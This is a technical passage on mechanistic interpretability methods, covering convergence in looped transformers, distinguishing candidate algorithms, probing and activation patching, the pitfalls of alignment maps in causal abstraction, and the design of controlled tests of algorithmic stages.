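Loops of only one or two layers show more clearly how updates shrink. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer language model in which layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7 each formed a separate loop. Within each loop, the change from one repetition to the next shrank quickly, usually over 5 to 10 repetitions. The change from one looped group to the next was much larger than the average change within a loop. Part of this larger change may come from the architecture, which mixes random noise into the input of each group.

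A loop may not have finished even when a repetition changes the activation only slightly. Late in training, successive changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.65, so the direction of change still varied between repetitions. Pappone and colleagues found that stopping as soon as the change was small could hurt predictions. They proposed stopping when the difference between two successive changes stays small for two repetitions in a row, which preserved quality over a wider range of thresholds.

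The advantage may come partly from waiting for the second repetition. If two changes have equal length s and cosine c, their difference has length s√(2 − 2c), which is between 0.84s and s for the measured cosines. The two rules therefore compare similar numbers with the threshold. The new rule can also fail when an activation moves steadily in a straight line, because the difference between successive changes is then zero.

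Shrinking changes don't guarantee a fixed point either. In Ouro, the change between successive loops became small even though the activation never settled. If successive changes in the same direction had sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the hundredth would be only 0.01, but the next 900 would add up to 2.3. Stream growth can make relative measures even more misleading. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found this in randomly initialised networks, where the cosine between loops suggested convergence while the activations kept growing.

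Even a true fixed point doesn't show how the network reached it. Each loop may bring the answer closer, or a loop may do nothing because an earlier one had already reached the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped networks on two simple tasks. In all of them, the relative update size fell below 0.01 in the last third of the loops. Skipping a single loop didn't change any correct answer in the 50 networks with enough solved examples to test. Yet accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%, so networks with similar late behaviour had learned very different things.

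Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded how many loops the answer at each position took to stop changing, and compared these counts across input lengths. The idealised values below show why length matters.

| Algorithm | 8 inputs | 16 inputs | 32 inputs | 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that takes three loops | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parallel scan | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Frontier, two positions per loop | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
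| Frontier, one position per loop | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

With eight inputs, the first three algorithms finish within one loop of each other, and all four could end in the same idle state. With 64 inputs, only the shortcut and the scan still finish close together. The network can compute an answer before it becomes readable, so the researchers also patched activations at chosen positions and loops. The damage spread only to positions that the frontier had not yet passed, and this boundary moved at the speed they had measured from the answers.

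## Testing whether a match is real

A network's layers can closely match the iterates of an algorithm even when the network computes its answer another way. A different algorithm may produce the same intermediate results, or a layer may hold a result that no later layer uses. Sometimes the comparison method itself creates the match. Each of these possibilities needs a separate test.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

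Some candidates, such as three Newton rounds and one eighth-order round, always give identical results. But most give different results on some inputs, and a researcher can work out which inputs before running the network.

Hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a visible token at every step, are useful for this. Suppose there are two states, each lasts to the next step with probability 90%, and each emits its own token, A or B, 70% of the time. After the sequence A, A, A, A, B, a bigram predictor, which uses only the last token, gives A a 44% chance of coming next, so it predicts B. A belief tracker, which updates the probability of each state after every token, gives A a 55% chance, so it predicts A. If each state emits its own token 99% of the time, the bigram predictor gives A 12% and the belief tracker gives it 17%. Both then predict B, so only the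 noisier model separates the two methods by their top prediction.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov models to 12 pretrained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without any training on the task, the language models generally came close to the best possible predictions as the sequences got longer. No classical algorithm matched them in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the hidden model's parameters explicitly and does well even on short sequences. Three classes remained:

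- linear n-gram predictors, which use a weighted sum of the last n tokens
- non-linear n-gram predictors, which also use combinations of those tokens
- spectral methods, which update a state vector with matrices estimated from short-sequence frequencies

Dai and colleagues proved that transformers can implement the linear n-gram, bigram and spectral predictors, so the architecture doesn't rule any of them out. The choice of hidden Markov model is more useful for telling them apart. When each token nearly revealed the state, all three had reached the best possible predictions by position 1,024. With noisy tokens and slowly changing states, the language model agreed with the linear n-gram predictor by position 64, while the other two still lagged behind at position 4,096.

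### Readable but unused

A network can make the same predictions as an algorithm without its layers holding the algorithm's intermediate results. A probe can find such a result in the activations, and patching can test whether later layers use it by replacing it with a different value. If they use it as the algorithm does, the output should change to the answer the algorithm gives after the same replacement.

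Dai and colleagues did this in the 28-layer model Qwen-3-1.7B. They chose pairs of sequences for which a candidate algorithm computes different beliefs, ran the model on one sequence, and patched its activation at a single position using the other. Of the three patches they compared, one replaced the whole activation, another replaced only its leading principal components, and the narrowest made the smallest change that caused a linear probe to read the other sequence's value. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model's top prediction becomes the one the algorithm predicts.

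With noisy tokens, a probe could read the best possible belief in the first three layers, but patching there failed, even when the patch replaced the whole activation. The patch changes only one position, so later attention layers can probably rebuild the belief from earlier tokens, which still belong to the original sequence. In later layers, all three patches worked. The bigram prediction was readable with both noisy and reliable tokens, but patching it had essentially no effect with noisy ones. In OLMo-2-1B, which did worse on the task, the belief was readable but no patch worked.

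The n-gram predictors had the strongest effect overall of the candidates tested. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate a predictor with a finite window, fitted by something like gradient descent. The comparison may favour this answer, because they patched next-token scores for the n-gram predictors but an internal state for the spectral method. Patching a finished prediction tends to redirect the output regardless of how the network computed it. For the same reason, replacing the whole activation at the last layer always succeeds. Failed patches, and successful ones well before the output, are better evidence about the algorithm.

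### A map that can fit any algorithm

To patch one intermediate value, a researcher has to know how the network stores it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In this framework, an algorithm abstracts a network if replacing any of the algorithm's intermediate values has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding replacement in the network. An alignment map specifies how the network stores a variable of the algorithm, and therefore which replacements correspond. It converts a layer's activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, inverts the map and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains the map by gradient descent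 until the network's outputs after these replacements match the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it. Their proof covers replacements whose values come from actual inputs, and it has five premises:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are
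- no two inputs have the same activation at any layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task

The second premise means each activation uniquely identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For every combination of base and source, the map can send the altered coordinates to an activation that produces the required output. The third premise guarantees that such an activation exists. The map therefore contains the algorithm, and the network only turns activations into outputs.

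Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to answer yes if the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. With a linear map, the network's match to a two-step algorithm was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seems to show where the network keeps the intermediate results. With a non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. In a second task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

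These maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new material catches some false matches. The other remedy is to restrict the map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a system implements a computation only relative to a suitable class of translations. For a network trained on the equality task, a rotation of the activations was enough. Sutter and colleagues likewise advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, one has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so.

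### Linear maps can create a link

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that a network adding two-digit numbers has a layer with two relevant coordinates. The coordinate x is 1 if the units digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but no later layer reads it. The coordinate y is normally 0, and pushing it above 2 or below −2 raises or lowers the tens digit of the answer by one. A researcher could choose the invertible linear map

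u = x, w = y − 1.5x,

and assign u to the carry. Take a base without a carry, so u = −1 and w = 1.5, and copy in u = 1 from a source with one. Inverting the map gives y = w + 1.5u = 3, and the tens digit goes up. The reverse swap lowers it, and a source with the same carry leaves it alone. Every intervention gives the right answer, although x has no influence on y in the network itself.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, proved that such maps exist whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the separation is clear enough. They found a case much like this one in Llama-3.1-8B. A rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions let them control the carry, but removing those two dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on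 average. Models sometimes compensate for a removed part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these dimensions for addition.

They also tested an algorithm that no competent language model should contain, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The same kind of map made Pythia-1B appear to follow it. A false algorithm like this is a useful control, because if the same kind of map fits it too, a match with the proposed algorithm is only weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

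Even without a trained map, the match need not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They compared every subset of its neurons with two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places, so the interventions identified neither the algorithm nor its location. XOR has only four input combinations, and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. Larger tasks allow many more interventions, which should rule out more candidates, but more than one may still remain.

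### Same function, different activations

Comparing activations directly avoids choosing an algorithm, but two networks can compute the same function with very different activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out fully for networks with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations and leaves every output the same. The hidden layer can also carry input directions irrelevant to the task if the second layer cancels or ignores them. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They did something similar in a non-linear digit classifier without changing its prediction for any training image.

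This also undermines the common method of comparing networks by predicting one network's activations linearly from another's. Suppose one network computes a + b, another computes a − b, and both keep a and b in their hidden layers. Each hidden layer predicts the other perfectly (R² = 1), although the functions differ. A third network also computes a + b but keeps only the sum. Predicting the first network's hidden layer from the third's gives an R² of 0.5 if a and b are independent with equal variance. The score is higher for different functions than for the same one because it depends on how much of the input each layer retains. In the simulations of Braun and colleagues, this kind of difference also mattered more than whether two networks computed the same function. The linear maps that Csordás and colleagues fitted between two Qwen models therefore can't establish a shared computation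 on their own.

Some constraints make hidden activations depend on the task. Networks that fit the data perfectly with the smallest possible weights all have the same table of dot products between hidden activations. Those that fit it perfectly with the least sensitivity to noise in their weights also share a table, though it can differ from the first. Requiring low test error or resistance to input noise doesn't determine the table. Weight decay favors small weights, so it may make comparisons of activations more meaningful, but the proofs cover only two-layer linear networks.

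### Networks whose algorithm is known

A detector of stages or algorithms should first succeed on a network where the correct result is already known. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which layer computes each variable. A detector that misses those layers, or reports boundaries where the program has none, needs correcting before anyone applies it to a trained network. However, compiled networks are unusually tidy. They give each variable its own coordinates, so a new variable can appear without any fall in rank, as in the eight-number network that kept its old values. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, contains transformers trained to behave like known programs under intervention, so their weights are closer to those of ordinary networks.

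A trained network can also serve if theory predicts its solution. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, used a graph network that finds shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating one update at every node v,

d(v) ← min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u, v)],

where d is the current distance from the starting node and w is the length of an edge. The network had two layers, one for each of two rounds. Earlier theory predicted that, with a penalty favouring sparse weights, ten parameters would be enough. The search recovered exactly that circuit from 18,240 connections. The test loss, which measures relative error in the distances, was 0.0578 for the whole network and 0.0545 for the circuit alone. With the circuit removed, it was 21,870.68.

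This is a clear success on an easy case. The sparsity penalty had left so few large weights that ranking connections by weight also found the circuit. In a denser network trained on seven graph tasks, ranking by weight did worse than the other methods on most tasks.

Testing a circuit by keeping it alone and by removing it doesn't always identify a single mechanism. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that combines six components by XOR to output x₂. One circuit is the first component, which is x₂ itself. Another is the second and fourth components, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which also combine to x₂. Either circuit alone gives the correct output, and removing either leaves an output that is always 0. Both circuits get perfect scores on the two tests, though they share no components.

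The circuit search also exposed a shortcut in a network that He, Jenne and colleagues trained to report both the shortest distance and whether a node can be reached. The network was 100% accurate on reachability across a large test set, but its weights showed that it derived reachability from its internal distance instead of searching the graph separately. It computed 2.6463 minus 0.2927 times that distance, which is positive only for internal distances below about 9, so a reachable node at the end of a long enough path should count as unreachable. The test graphs did not distinguish this shortcut from a true search, but graphs with very long edges would.

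### Twelve blocks and three rounds

Suppose a 12-block network learns to report the largest of eight numbers, and the proposed algorithm is a knockout tournament. For the input 3, 9, 4, 1, 7, 2, 8, 5, the first round leaves 9, 4, 7 and 8, the second leaves 9 and 8, and the third leaves 9. Three other algorithms would give the same output on every input: a running maximum from left to right, a tournament that pairs the first number with the fifth, and a single step that compares all eight. The test therefore has to use intermediate results. The proposed tournament, for example, compares 4 with 1 and keeps the 4, but none of the other algorithms compares those two numbers alone.

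Before looking at any activations, the researcher writes down the predictions and how close a result must be to count as a match. If the rounds stretch evenly, the boundaries should fall after blocks 4 and 8. With an allowed error of one block, which might seem reasonable, random placement would pass 16% of the time, because 9 of the 55 ways to place two boundaries between 12 blocks are close enough. Random placement would pass in at least four of five networks only 0.3% of the time.

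However, random placement is too easy a standard to beat. In a 12-block network, the straight-line rule of Lombardo and colleagues would find boundaries after blocks 3 and 9 even in a smooth arch, and those boundaries are within the allowance. Training networks of other depths distinguishes between the two explanations.

| Blocks | Boundaries if three rounds stretch evenly | Boundaries the rule finds in a smooth arch |
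|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4 | 1.5 and 4.5 |
| 12 | 4 and 8 | 3 and 9 |
| 24 | 8 and 16 | 6 and 18 |

At each depth, the researcher trains at least five networks from different random starting weights and reports each network's results separately. The networks may learn different algorithms, like the models of Li and colleagues, and an average might then describe none of them. The researcher takes candidate stage boundaries from the dimension and update curves and compares them with the boundaries from untrained copies of the networks.

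The next step is to train probes for the four pair maxima and the two later winners, with some numbers held out of training. Two controls train the same probes, one on the untrained copies and the other on trained networks with the target values shuffled between inputs. Any alignment map also has to be tested on a false algorithm, such as one in which the smaller number in a pair advances to the next round. Swapping layers can test whether the blocks within a proposed round are interchangeable.

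The interventions come last, on inputs that played no part in training the probes or maps. For the example input, the tournament predicts these answers:

| After block | Change | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | First pair's maximum from 9 to 2 | 8 |
| 4 | Second pair's maximum from 4 to 6 | 9 |
| 4 | Second pair's maximum from 4 to 10 | 10 |
| 8 | First half's maximum from 9 to 4 | 8 |
| 8 | First pair's maximum from 9 to 2 | 9 |

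In the second and last rows, the output is predicted not to change. A patch that merely disrupts the network would be unlikely to produce those results along with the others. Removing the directions that hold the pair maxima after block 4 should also make the answer wrong, while removing the same number of random directions should not. If the first three changes work only after block 6, the first round ends later than predicted. If the change in the last row still lowers the output to 8, later blocks still use the pair maxima, and the second round isn't finished at block 8.
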